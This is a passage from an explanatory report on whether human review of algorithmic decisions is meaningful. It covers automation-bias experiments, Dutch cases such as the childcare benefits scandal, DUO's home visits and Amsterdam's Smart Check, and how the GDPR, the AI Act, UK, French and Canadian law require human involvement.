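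*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether reviewers catch errors. A creditor can win a default judgment when the debtor never responds, so the court itself has to notice any defect in the claim. In the experiment, 66 law students checked debt cases from Los Angeles against seven legal requirements. Half used an assistant that recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement, with a short explanation and quotations from the file.

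The assistant raised average accuracy from about 88% to 94% and cut the time per requirement by about a quarter. The students caught most of its mistakes. They still accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly, but the assistant prevented more errors than it caused.

The figures for serious defects are less certain. In 11 reviews of cases that the court should have rejected outright, unaided students rejected 8 (73%) and assisted students 9 (82%). The gain was larger for claims that asked for too much money, from 11 to 17 out of 18. On one requirement, the debtor's address, assisted students made fewer mistakes overall but found slightly fewer of the real defects. A tool can therefore reduce total errors without reducing the kind that costs a debtor money.

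Larger trials are now under way in working courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with training on how to use it, the same assistant with general training, or general training alone. Judges trained on the tool were more likely to adopt it, but higher adoption does not show that they notice when the assistant is wrong.

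### When an explanation helps

Explanations often make an output more convincing without helping reviewers see why it is wrong. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. When the AI explained its answers, participants accepted them more often, whether the answers were right or wrong. Worledge and colleagues cite this and similar results as their reason for giving students quotations from the file instead of an account of the model's reasoning. They add that a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

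Explanations reduce over-reliance on an AI when they make checking its answer easy compared with doing the task alone, a general lesson that *Trusting the Tool* also draws. In experiments from 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the way out of a maze while an AI suggested an exit. In a difficult maze, a highlighted route let people check the suggestion much faster than they could have solved the maze themselves, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. In an easy maze, the explanation made little difference.

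A similar difference appears in legal work. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighted passages in a legal complaint cut working time by 30%, with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries saved no time and did not improve the work. A highlight sends the reader to the source, whereas anyone who wants to check a summary has to compare it with the whole document. The default judgment experiment can't show how much its quotations helped, because no group saw the assistant's recommendations without them.

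If Smit's screen lists "three addresses in two years", he can confirm the addresses in seconds. But confirming them doesn't show that they indicate fraud, and seeing a correct fact on the screen may make that doubtful inference look sound.

In the JRC experiment, screens marked each characteristic with plus or minus signs, so professionals using the generic model could see that it gave men points for being men. This did not make them less likely to follow the model. The experiment also suggests that an explanation can fully expose discrimination and have no effect if reviewers do not think it is their job to act on it.

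### Deciding before seeing the output

Asking reviewers for their own answer first reduces over-reliance on the AI. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people, who had to replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates. Some chose before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it. Overall, people followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations.

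The designs did not eliminate the problem, and participants tended to dislike the ones that helped most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. An office that introduced the method for everyone might therefore irritate its other officials while helping mainly the most thoughtful ones.

Extra effort can make reviewers miss more errors if it is required only when they disagree with the algorithm. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half of them only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type in corrections missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. That would be a bad tradeoff in a benefits office if each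 missed error were a wrongful refusal.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was more accurate, but when the person was more accurate, the combination tended to outperform both.

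So the same result can count as a success or a failure. Gosciak's caseworkers improved by 21 percentage points but still did worse than the better chatbots they were using. The law students in Los Angeles are a partial exception. On most requirements, they and the assistant did slightly better together than either did alone, though Worledge and colleagues could not rule out chance. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined are from 2020 to 2023, before most current language models existed. If people keep overriding correct answers at the same rate, better models will make it more common for the combination to do worse on average than the model alone.

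How often reviewers catch errors also depends heavily on the type of error. In the emissions experiment, workers caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the definitions. Reviewing officials probably have the same difficulty. They can see a misplaced comma on the page, but they have to know the law to see that software has counted the wrong kind of income.

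The studies also differ in their participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The other four studies all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work.

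Expertise alone doesn't ensure that reviewers catch errors, though. The professional caseworkers in Gosciak's study still followed wrong suggestions on easy questions, and their years of experience made little difference to their scores. They had no way to check the suggestions. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had the caller's account and the family's records, which may explain their better performance more than their training does.

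Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers did not help in the emissions experiment. The bonus was small, and it could not teach workers a definition they didn't know. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, earlier research had found that automation bias decreases when people must answer to others for their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that seem to affect the strength of this bias.

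It also reports that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when they made the first three AI figures either all right or all wrong. But three figures may be too few to form a habit, while an official who has used a model for two years has seen thousands of its scores.

Experiments reproduce workload less well than any other factor. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance. The law students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's staff average four minutes. Worledge and colleagues audited 92 requests for default judgment and found that six had defects serious enough for rejection, but the court had granted all 92. The staff had missed these defects while working without an algorithm. A municipality that compares its reviewers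 with an ideal official who reads everything and never tires will blame the software for some errors that its officials would have made anyway.

For the same reason, automation bias is difficult to prove in a single case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that people often disagree about what the unbiased outcome would have been, especially where fairness is at stake, and concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. If Smit wrongly refuses Jansen, an expert could tell the court that officials under time pressure tend to follow a high score. Smit could reply that he would have refused her anyway, and no experiment can show what he would have done with the score hidden.

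## What happened when Dutch public bodies relied on human checks?

In the two best-known Dutch cases, the childcare benefits scandal and the fraud checks on students living away from home, discrimination occurred even though officials reviewed what the software had selected. The tax authority reports that people check most of what its selection tools flag, but it can't show that those checks are meaningful. Amsterdam tested a model for bias before and during a pilot, then abandoned the model.

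### Childcare benefits

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs. It pays in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and settles the exact amount later, so a family can owe money without having done anything wrong. In the 2010s, a department of the tax authority handled these payments.

From 2013 the department used a model to choose which applications officials would review by hand. The model had learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications, and it gave each new one a risk score. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, states that the reviewing officials received no information about why an application had received a high score.

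An official can't easily review a suspicion without knowing what it is. If a flag shows that a parent claimed more hours than the childcare centre reported, the official can compare the two figures and close the file. If it shows only "high risk", the official has nothing to compare, and the parent can send a contract, then bank statements, then timesheets without settling the matter.

The officials could still approve an application. But according to Amnesty, the tax authority suspended the benefits of selected parents and subjected them to hostile investigations, so a score could harm a family before anyone had reached a conclusion.

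The AP investigated the department's use of nationality, a narrower subject than the quality of its reviews. Its report of 17 July 2020 found that parts of the working method between January 2014 and May 2018 were discriminatory and unlawful, according to the Dutch IT news site Computable. One violation was the use of nationality in the risk model. Officials also used nationality without the model when they looked for organised fraud. For instance, they requested a list of all applicants from one country because they suspected some of them.

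The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) missed its own deadline for a sanction because it was short of staff. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. Ministers acknowledged institutional racism in 2022, because officials had treated nationality as a fraud risk and a reason for extra checks, according to the AP's plan for 2025.

### How much was the model's fault?

The model partly explains why some families came under review. A review could ruin them because, for years, parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the entire benefit for that year.

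Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €11,000. The parents have to pay the remaining €1,000 but can prove only €800 of it. Under the all-or-nothing rule they had to repay €11,000. If the benefit had been proportional to the costs they could prove, they would have repaid much less:

€11,000 × (200 ÷ 12,000) ≈ €183

The Council of State accepted the strict rule until October 2019. Even an official who knew exactly why the model had flagged this family would still have billed them €11,000. The tax authority then made such debts harder to repay by refusing ordinary payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

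Other families lost their benefits without the model's involvement. In 2014, officials who suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the department, advised that the department had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the advice.

The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Not all of these parents were victims of an algorithm. The model gave people an unequal chance of being reviewed, but the law and the recovery policy meant that a review could seriously harm anyone who had lost a receipt.

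The benefits agency, now separate from the tax authority, still uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large sums. This algorithm, called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance"), is meant to help them report changes in time. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency report from 5 December. But in May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that colleagues who investigate benefits abuse could read the guides' notes. A parent who mentions a new partner to a guide may therefore be informing a fraud investigator. Even a guide who handles the case carefully can't prevent this, because investigators can open the file.

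### DUO's home visits

DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim the higher grant while living at home. Until 2023 DUO looked for them in four steps:

1. Software gave students a risk score, which DUO used to draw up a list for checking.
2. DUO staff went through the list, looked at each student's living situation and decided whether a home visit was necessary.
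3. An outside firm visited the address or questioned neighbours, and sent DUO a report.
4. DUO decided from the report whether the student was entitled to the grant. If not, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

People were therefore involved in three of the four steps. The software was also much easier to understand than the childcare model. It used only the student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address (PONT Data&Privacy, *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach*, 2024). Younger students and those who lived near their parents received higher risk scores. Van Huffelen and Dijkgraaf confirmed that vocational education (mbo) counted as the highest risk and a research university as the lowest (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2024).

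The criteria did not include origin, but students with a non-European migration background scored higher on them, so DUO selected these students more often for checks and home visits. This is indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. According to Computable, the AP concluded in November 2024 that DUO had no objective justification for the criteria and that its use of the algorithm was discriminatory and therefore unlawful. DUO had also never evaluated whether the algorithm worked.

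Staff in the second step could spare a student a visit, but they could do little to correct an unbalanced list. Suppose two groups of students are equally large and equally honest, but the software lists 600 students from the first group and 400 from the second. If staff drop 30% of the listed students from each group, 420 and 280 remain, and the first group still gets 60% of the visits. To restore the balance, staff would have to know that the list was skewed and drop a larger share of the overrepresented group. They also could not add a student the software had missed, such as one who kept an address 80 kilometres away but never left home, because they saw only the students on the list.

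A first investigation had shown that students with a migration background were overrepresented. Statistics Netherlands then examined the question with data the first investigators lacked. Its results suggested that the bias was stronger than previously thought and extended to the home visits. The staff's selection therefore did not remove the bias and may have added to it. For instance, staff seem to have exempted some student houses from visits under the old procedure. That may have been sensible, but it would favour the kinds of students who usually live in such houses.

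A home visit is also a burden in itself. Press reports on the checks in June 2023 included complaints of careless and inappropriate behaviour during visits. Even if an accurate decision in the fourth step let a student who really lived at the address keep the grant, an inspector would already have come to the door or questioned the neighbours.

*Onderzoeksrapport DUO Beheersing privacyaspecten proces uitwonendencontrole* (2023), by the government's internal auditors, Auditdienst Rijk, called for DUO to protect students' privacy better. The cabinet apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That November it set aside about €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. DUO has stopped using risk scores and now selects students at random. Staff remove only vulnerable groups from the list, such as students who live in care institutions.

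Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) calls for strict regulation of risk profiling. The DUO case is a good argument for this, because the checks would have been just as discriminatory even if a trained official could have explained the three criteria to any student.

### The tax authority's selection instruments

The AP has kept the tax authority under closer supervision since April 2024, in a programme planned to last five years. In March 2025 it asked about the authority's selection instruments, the software that picks out tax returns and other files for attention. The authority had more than 100 in use, the oldest from about 1994. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) summarises the answers:

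| Answer | Share of instruments |
|---|---|
| A person intervenes | More than 75% |
| No person intervenes | Almost 15% |
| Selection criteria come from general experience | 40% |
| Selection criteria come from statistical analysis | Under 10% |
| Nobody recorded where the criteria came from | Almost 15% |
| Uses characteristics such as age, sex or nationality | More than 20% |
| Has a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | Under 10% |
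| Has no DPIA and no known plan for one | More than 80% |

Only a few instruments used machine learning to set or weigh their criteria. The authority had tested very few for bias and had not carried out a human rights assessment for any of them.

When the authority reports that a person intervenes, it means that someone handles the selected file. Its answer doesn't show how long that person spends on the file, whether they have the relevant data, whether they can change the outcome, or whether they have ever disagreed with the software.

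The figures on selection criteria give a specific reason for doubt. An official can check whether Ms Bakker made a beginner's mistake with her mortgage interest, because the reason for selecting her is known. If a colleague wrote the rule in 1995 and nobody recorded why, the official can still examine the whole return, but can't judge whether there was a good reason to select it.

The AP does not accept general experience as a justification for selecting people, and cites its DUO investigation. It accepted a rule that compares a return with data from an employer or bank. But it rejected the explanation that a file goes to a specialised team, because that only describes where the file goes.

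The instruments without human intervention may still be lawful if selection does not seriously affect anyone. The authority would normally establish this in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

The AP was also concerned that the same people could be selected repeatedly. In a 2023 case before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, the software had selected a woman's tax return because officials had corrected an earlier one and because her deduction for medical costs was high for her income. Rules like these could repeatedly affect chronically ill people with little money.

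Earlier corrections are a poor measure of risk if the authority checks some people more than others. Suppose two taxpayers each have a 30% chance of making a mistake in any year. Over ten years, officials check one of them every year and the other once:

- Checked every year: 10 × 0.3 = 3 expected corrections
- Checked once: 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 expected corrections

The first taxpayer now looks ten times as risky as the second, although both are equally careless. Even if every correction is right and every official is conscientious, the records will still give officials a reason to check the same person again.

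Five weeks before the AP sent its findings, Van Marum and Struycken (2025) had told parliament in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het bericht dat bestuursorganen risicoprofilering mogen toepassen* that, as far as they knew, risk selection by public bodies affected people only after meaningful human intervention.

### The plan and its first year

The AP gave the tax authority until 1 December 2025 to send a plan for testing its instruments, and the tax authority sent it that day. *PID Selectie-instrumenten* (2025) covers 102 instruments. Teams with legal, technical and ethical expertise are to test each selection rule, the instrument as a whole and the work process around it, including what people do with a selected file. The tax authority also promised a guideline on meaningful human intervention.

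The plan leaves out customs and the benefits agency, so it does not cover the organisation now responsible for childcare benefits. It also excludes redress for past decisions. If a team finds in 2026 that a rule from 2010 was discriminatory, the project will change the rule but won't look for the people it affected.

In *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), a letter dated 23 February, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) called the plan a solid basis but said its success would depend on how the authority carried it out. The authority wanted to finish testing the riskiest instruments by 31 December 2026 and repair them afterwards. The AP warned that delay could lead to heavier enforcement.

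The two organisations did not yet agree on what the teams should look for. The tax authority's definition of meaningful human intervention relied mainly on whether the reviewing official could judge if a selection was correct. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) replied in *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten* that the official must also be able to take the final decision, consider individual circumstances and change the automated outcome. If an official saw that the software was wrong to select Bakker but had no authority to do anything about it, the review could pass under the tax authority's definition but would fail under the AP's.

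To test whether a rule discriminates by selecting people of a particular origin too often, the tax authority may need data on origin, which the GDPR largely forbids it to use. In September 2026 the AP told the finance ministry that the tax authority may use such sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*).

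On 11 November 2026 the AP published its assessment of the period from 2024 to mid-2026. The tax authority failed on ten of the twelve subjects the AP examined, as Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports. It still could not show that meaningful human intervention took place, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in its selection criteria. It also lacked sufficient systems for recording who looks at which data. The AP raised this as a security problem, but such records could also help prove that an official had opened a file before deciding on it.

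The state secretary called the assessment, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), sharp and clear in the letter that accompanied it. A spokesperson for the tax authority said it would take several more years to get data protection in order everywhere. The GDPR requires the authority to demonstrate that its officials review files well, and more than a year after the AP's request it could not. The AP's finding does not prove that officials simply approve what the software selects, and some of them may review files very well.

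### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to know whether a model could be fairer than its staff at choosing which social assistance applications to investigate. Reporters from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* followed the project and published their account in June 2025.

Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Ms Jansen's three addresses could have counted there too. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal someone's background indirectly. They chose a model that adds up each characteristic's separate contribution, so that a person can see which characteristics raised a score.

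The model could not refuse anyone, and staff still had to go through their checklist before an investigation. The city also had outside experts examine the model. It consulted a council that represents people on benefits, and the council opposed the project.

Before the pilot, the developers tested the model on old cases. It wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, even though it had no data on nationality. It had learned from earlier investigations, and the characteristics it used may be more common in some groups.

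The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which means that some past cases counted more than others. A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose earlier investigations found problems with 60 of 100 foreign applicants and 40 of 100 Dutch ones. The developers could give the cases these weights:

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, problem found | 60 | 5/6 | 50 |
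| Foreign, no problem | 40 | 5/4 | 50 |
| Dutch, problem found | 40 | 5/4 | 50 |
| Dutch, no problem | 60 | 5/6 | 50 |

With the weights, half of each group counts as a problem, so the model is less likely to treat characteristics typical of foreign applicants as warning signs. This is an improvement if the original difference between the groups came from biased investigations, but it makes the model less accurate if the difference was real.

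After reweighting, the model looked fairer on the old cases. In the spring of 2023 the city tried it on almost 1,600 new applications over about three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It was no better than the staff at finding problem applications, and it would not have reduced the number of people under investigation, one of the project's aims. The city stopped the project in November 2023.

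The reversal may be partly due to chance, because only a small share of the 1,600 applications was flagged, and dividing those by sex or nationality leaves small groups. New applicants may also have differed from the people in the old files. Either way, the city had no good evidence that the model was fair, so stopping was reasonable. Staff continued to choose whom to investigate, which doesn't guarantee fairness either.

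### What the four cases have in common

In all four cases, people handled the files that the software selected but could do little about who was selected. A reviewing official sees one file at a time, and every file may contain a plausible reason for a check. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares the people on the list with those who are not on it. The childcare benefits officials could not make that comparison, because they did not know why they had been given a file. DUO's staff could have understood the three criteria, but their task was to decide about visits, not to question the list.

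The AP's current conditions for risk selection address this by requiring tests for discrimination as well as human intervention. Of the four, only Amsterdam ran such tests both before it started and on live cases, and it found the problem itself within months. It took parents, a lawyer, journalists and members of parliament several years to expose the childcare scandal. Journalists revealed the DUO checks about a decade after the checks began. The tax authority learned how little it had written down only when the regulator sent it a questionnaire.

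Outsiders could not have tested most of these systems. In February 2020, a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind the fraud detection system SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was not transparent enough for anyone to check. The court ruled this way even though officials investigated SyRI's reports before taking any decision.

The harm from a missed error also differed. It depended on the law and on what the organisation did after selecting someone, and had little to do with the quality of the software. A wrongly selected family could lose a year's childcare benefit over €200 it could not account for, while a wrongly selected applicant in Amsterdam faced an investigation.

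Missing records also made redress expensive. DUO had used a discriminatory selection for so long that the government chose to repay students as a group, probably including some who did live with their parents. The tax authority has not yet reached the question of redress. If it finds an unlawful rule among its 102 instruments, it will need to know whom the rule selected, what the official did with each file, and whether the outcome would have been different without the rule.

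## How do other laws write the requirement?

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person's part in a decision determines whether the ban on solely automated decisions applies. The EU's AI Act instead bases its requirement for human involvement on the risk of the system, and the Canadian government bases its requirement on the likely impact of the decision. British law has kept the European test but now mostly allows solely automated decisions, provided that people can ask for human intervention afterwards. Under some of these rules, the municipality's model could refuse Ms Jansen's application by itself.

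### Oversight of a system

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The municipality is the deployer of the model that scored Jansen, and also the provider if it built the model itself.

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

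- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it only requires the provider to enable people to "remain aware" of it. A warning on Mr Smit's screen might meet this requirement, but it would hardly help him find a wrong flag in twelve minutes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the focus on providers because it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The company that sold the model does not decide how many flags Smit gets each day.

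The municipality does decide that, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out its duties. It must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could reasonably include enough time, but the article does not mention workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The municipality must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think that normal use creates certain risks. It must keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, though six months may be too short for a dispute that goes to court.

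A deployer must also tell people if it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. It would therefore have to tell Jansen about the model even if Smit judged her application himself. In that case, the GDPR's rules on explaining automated decisions probably would not help her.

Neither article generally requires a person to judge each case. If the model refuses every application above 70 while a supervisor watches a dashboard and can reverse any refusal or stop the software, the arrangement might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. But nobody has judged Jansen's application, so Article 22 of the GDPR would still prohibit the refusal. Conversely, Smit may study Jansen's file so carefully that Article 22 does not apply, while the provider breaches the AI Act because it never told him what the model gets wrong. The municipality needs to comply with both laws.

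Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results from remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that recognises faces in a crowd, but it has no similar requirement for benefits scores. At least two competent people must separately verify a biometric match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities.

### What applies in December 2026

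Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. The lawmakers explained that the technical standards and national supervisory structures were late. This regulation is separate from the proposal to reword Article 22 of the GDPR, which is still under negotiation.

The deadline for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These uses include access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

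If a system was already on the market or in use before the new date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly, though public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to Cuatrecasas, a system qualifies for this exception if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the new date. If one municipality buys a scoring model in November 2027, another could apparently buy the same model in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

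This gives the municipality an incentive to leave a fault in its model uncorrected. If in 2028 it corrects the way the model treats house moves, and the correction counts as a significant change, the full set of duties applies immediately instead of two years later.

Some parts of the AI Act already apply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the consolidated text, gives 2 August 2026 as the general application date. Article 86, on explanations, has no separate date, but its present effect is uncertain because the rules that define high-risk systems have been postponed. The municipality must also take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Until the European Union softened this duty in July, organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

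The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The amendment also lets deployers do this, under the same strict conditions. The municipality could use such data to check whether its model wrongly flags some groups more often. It does not yet have a duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer, and the GDPR and Dutch law still govern Smit's part in the decision.

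### Laws that let software decide

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) treats a decision as solely automated when it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The British statute now contains the word "meaningful", which in EU data protection law comes from guidelines. Anyone assessing whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. If Smit refuses Jansen mainly because she scored 82, that weighs against finding his involvement meaningful.

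But the new Articles 22A to 22D attach much weaker consequences to this test. A controller may generally take solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The main restriction is that a decision based even partly on sensitive data, such as health data, needs explicit consent, or a contract or law together with a substantial public interest. For all solely automated decisions with such effects, the controller must tell people about the decision and let them give their view, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

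Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local authorities, identifies two roles for human review in this system. Human review determines whether a decision is solely automated, and data protection law also requires it. In the first role, Smit reviews the case before a refusal, which can take the decision outside the safeguards. In the second, he reviews it afterwards, as one of those safeguards.

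The statute does not define meaningful involvement. A minister can do so in regulations, with Parliament's approval, and can also add to the safeguards. Regulations could give officials more certainty than they have under the GDPR, for instance by requiring access to the whole file. But a government under pressure to cut costs could also use them to declare a quick check sufficient. In the meantime, DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026) reports that the British regulator may prioritise enforcement against systems that lack transparency or fail to offer meaningful human intervention.

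The same Act contains two other versions of the requirement. The police can withhold the information and the other safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and that person's involvement must be meaningful. The suspect does not have to request the reconsideration and may never know that it happened.

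For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. An officer who can click "accept" or "reject" has that opportunity, even if they always click the same one. A review that would probably be a token gesture in a benefits office is therefore enough to keep an intelligence service's decision from counting as entirely automated.

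France also lets public bodies take individual decisions by software alone, under the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by national law. The Constitutional Council upheld this in June 2018 because the legislation set several limits. The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the software may not use sensitive data. Software alone may not decide an administrative appeal against the decision.

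The Council also required the public body to control the system and any changes to it well enough to explain to the affected person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system dealt with their case. A public body therefore may not let software decide alone if the software can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

This does not exclude every learned model. The municipality's model learned its pattern once, from old investigations, and may not have changed since. But the municipality would still have to explain Jansen's 82 in detail, which is difficult with hundreds of weights that nobody can interpret. Claiming secrecy would not help, because a French public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if a legally protected secret prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works.

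### What the official found out first

If Smit worked for a British council and really judged Jansen's application, Jansen would lose the safeguards for solely automated decisions. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that administrative law can partly fill this gap. Courts would ask whether the official had a sufficient basis for relying on the system.

The argument rests on a 1976 case about schools. The council of Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive ones. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the next school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State considered the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to return to the earlier scheme.

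Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers, so he had not informed himself adequately.

Huq applies this duty to the software as well as the applicant. If an AI system materially influences a decision, a reasonable inquiry should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much the authority must find out depends on the legislation and on how heavily it relies on the output. Suppose Smit refuses Jansen mainly because of her score, and nobody at the council has asked how often the model is wrong about tenants with temporary contracts. Jansen could argue that the council lacked information it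 needed to decide rationally. If Smit instead refuses her because her bank statements show savings above the limit, his knowledge of the model hardly matters.

In this respect the argument works better than the Dutch regulator's rule. Under that rule, Smit can fail the test because he does not know the model, even when he investigates an application from scratch.

In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court said the duty leaves it mainly to the public authority to decide what to investigate and how far. A judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because more research would have been sensible. Jansen would have to show that the missing facts about the model were so central that the decision was irrational without them.

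Paul Craig, whose administrative law textbook Huq builds on, doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq replies that courts can keep the standard, because information about the system becomes central as soon as an authority relies heavily on it. Craig's doubt seems justified in practice, because an applicant who does not know how much the council relied on a score will have trouble proving that the council should have asked more about it.

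It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. The duty belongs to the authority, so a council might answer that its data analyst had tested the model thoroughly, even if Smit had never heard of the tests.

The law firm Browne Jacobson warns in *AI in local decision making* that a local authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of important inputs. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, lectured on the ways judicial review is and is not yet suited to examining automated decisions.

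The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is more critical. In September 2026, its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found gaps that leave people without redress. People often do not know that someone has used AI in a way that affects them. The committee also objected that technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, while the law does not target the companies that build them. Article 14 of the AI Act will target those companies once it applies.

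### Human involvement by level of impact

Canada's federal government decides in advance which decisions need a person. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Before using such a system, a department must complete an impact assessment and publish the result. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* produces a percentage score, which places the project at one of four levels.

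In the 2023 version of the directive, the levels had these consequences:

| Level | Likely impact | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | None required |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | None required |
| III | High, possibly difficult to reverse and ongoing | Specific intervention points, and a person takes the final decision |
| IV | Very high, often irreversible and perpetual | The same as Level III |

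The higher levels also require more training for staff. A senior official must approve a Level III system before the department uses it, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, must approve a Level IV system.

This design avoids a difficulty in Article 22. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the rules apply even when an officer makes the final decision, so an organisation cannot escape them by adding a nominal reviewer. The guide expressly includes systems that estimate the probability of fraud or generate a score about a client, and it counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. A Canadian department could therefore not treat Jansen's flag as only a preliminary step, as Dutch public bodies often can.

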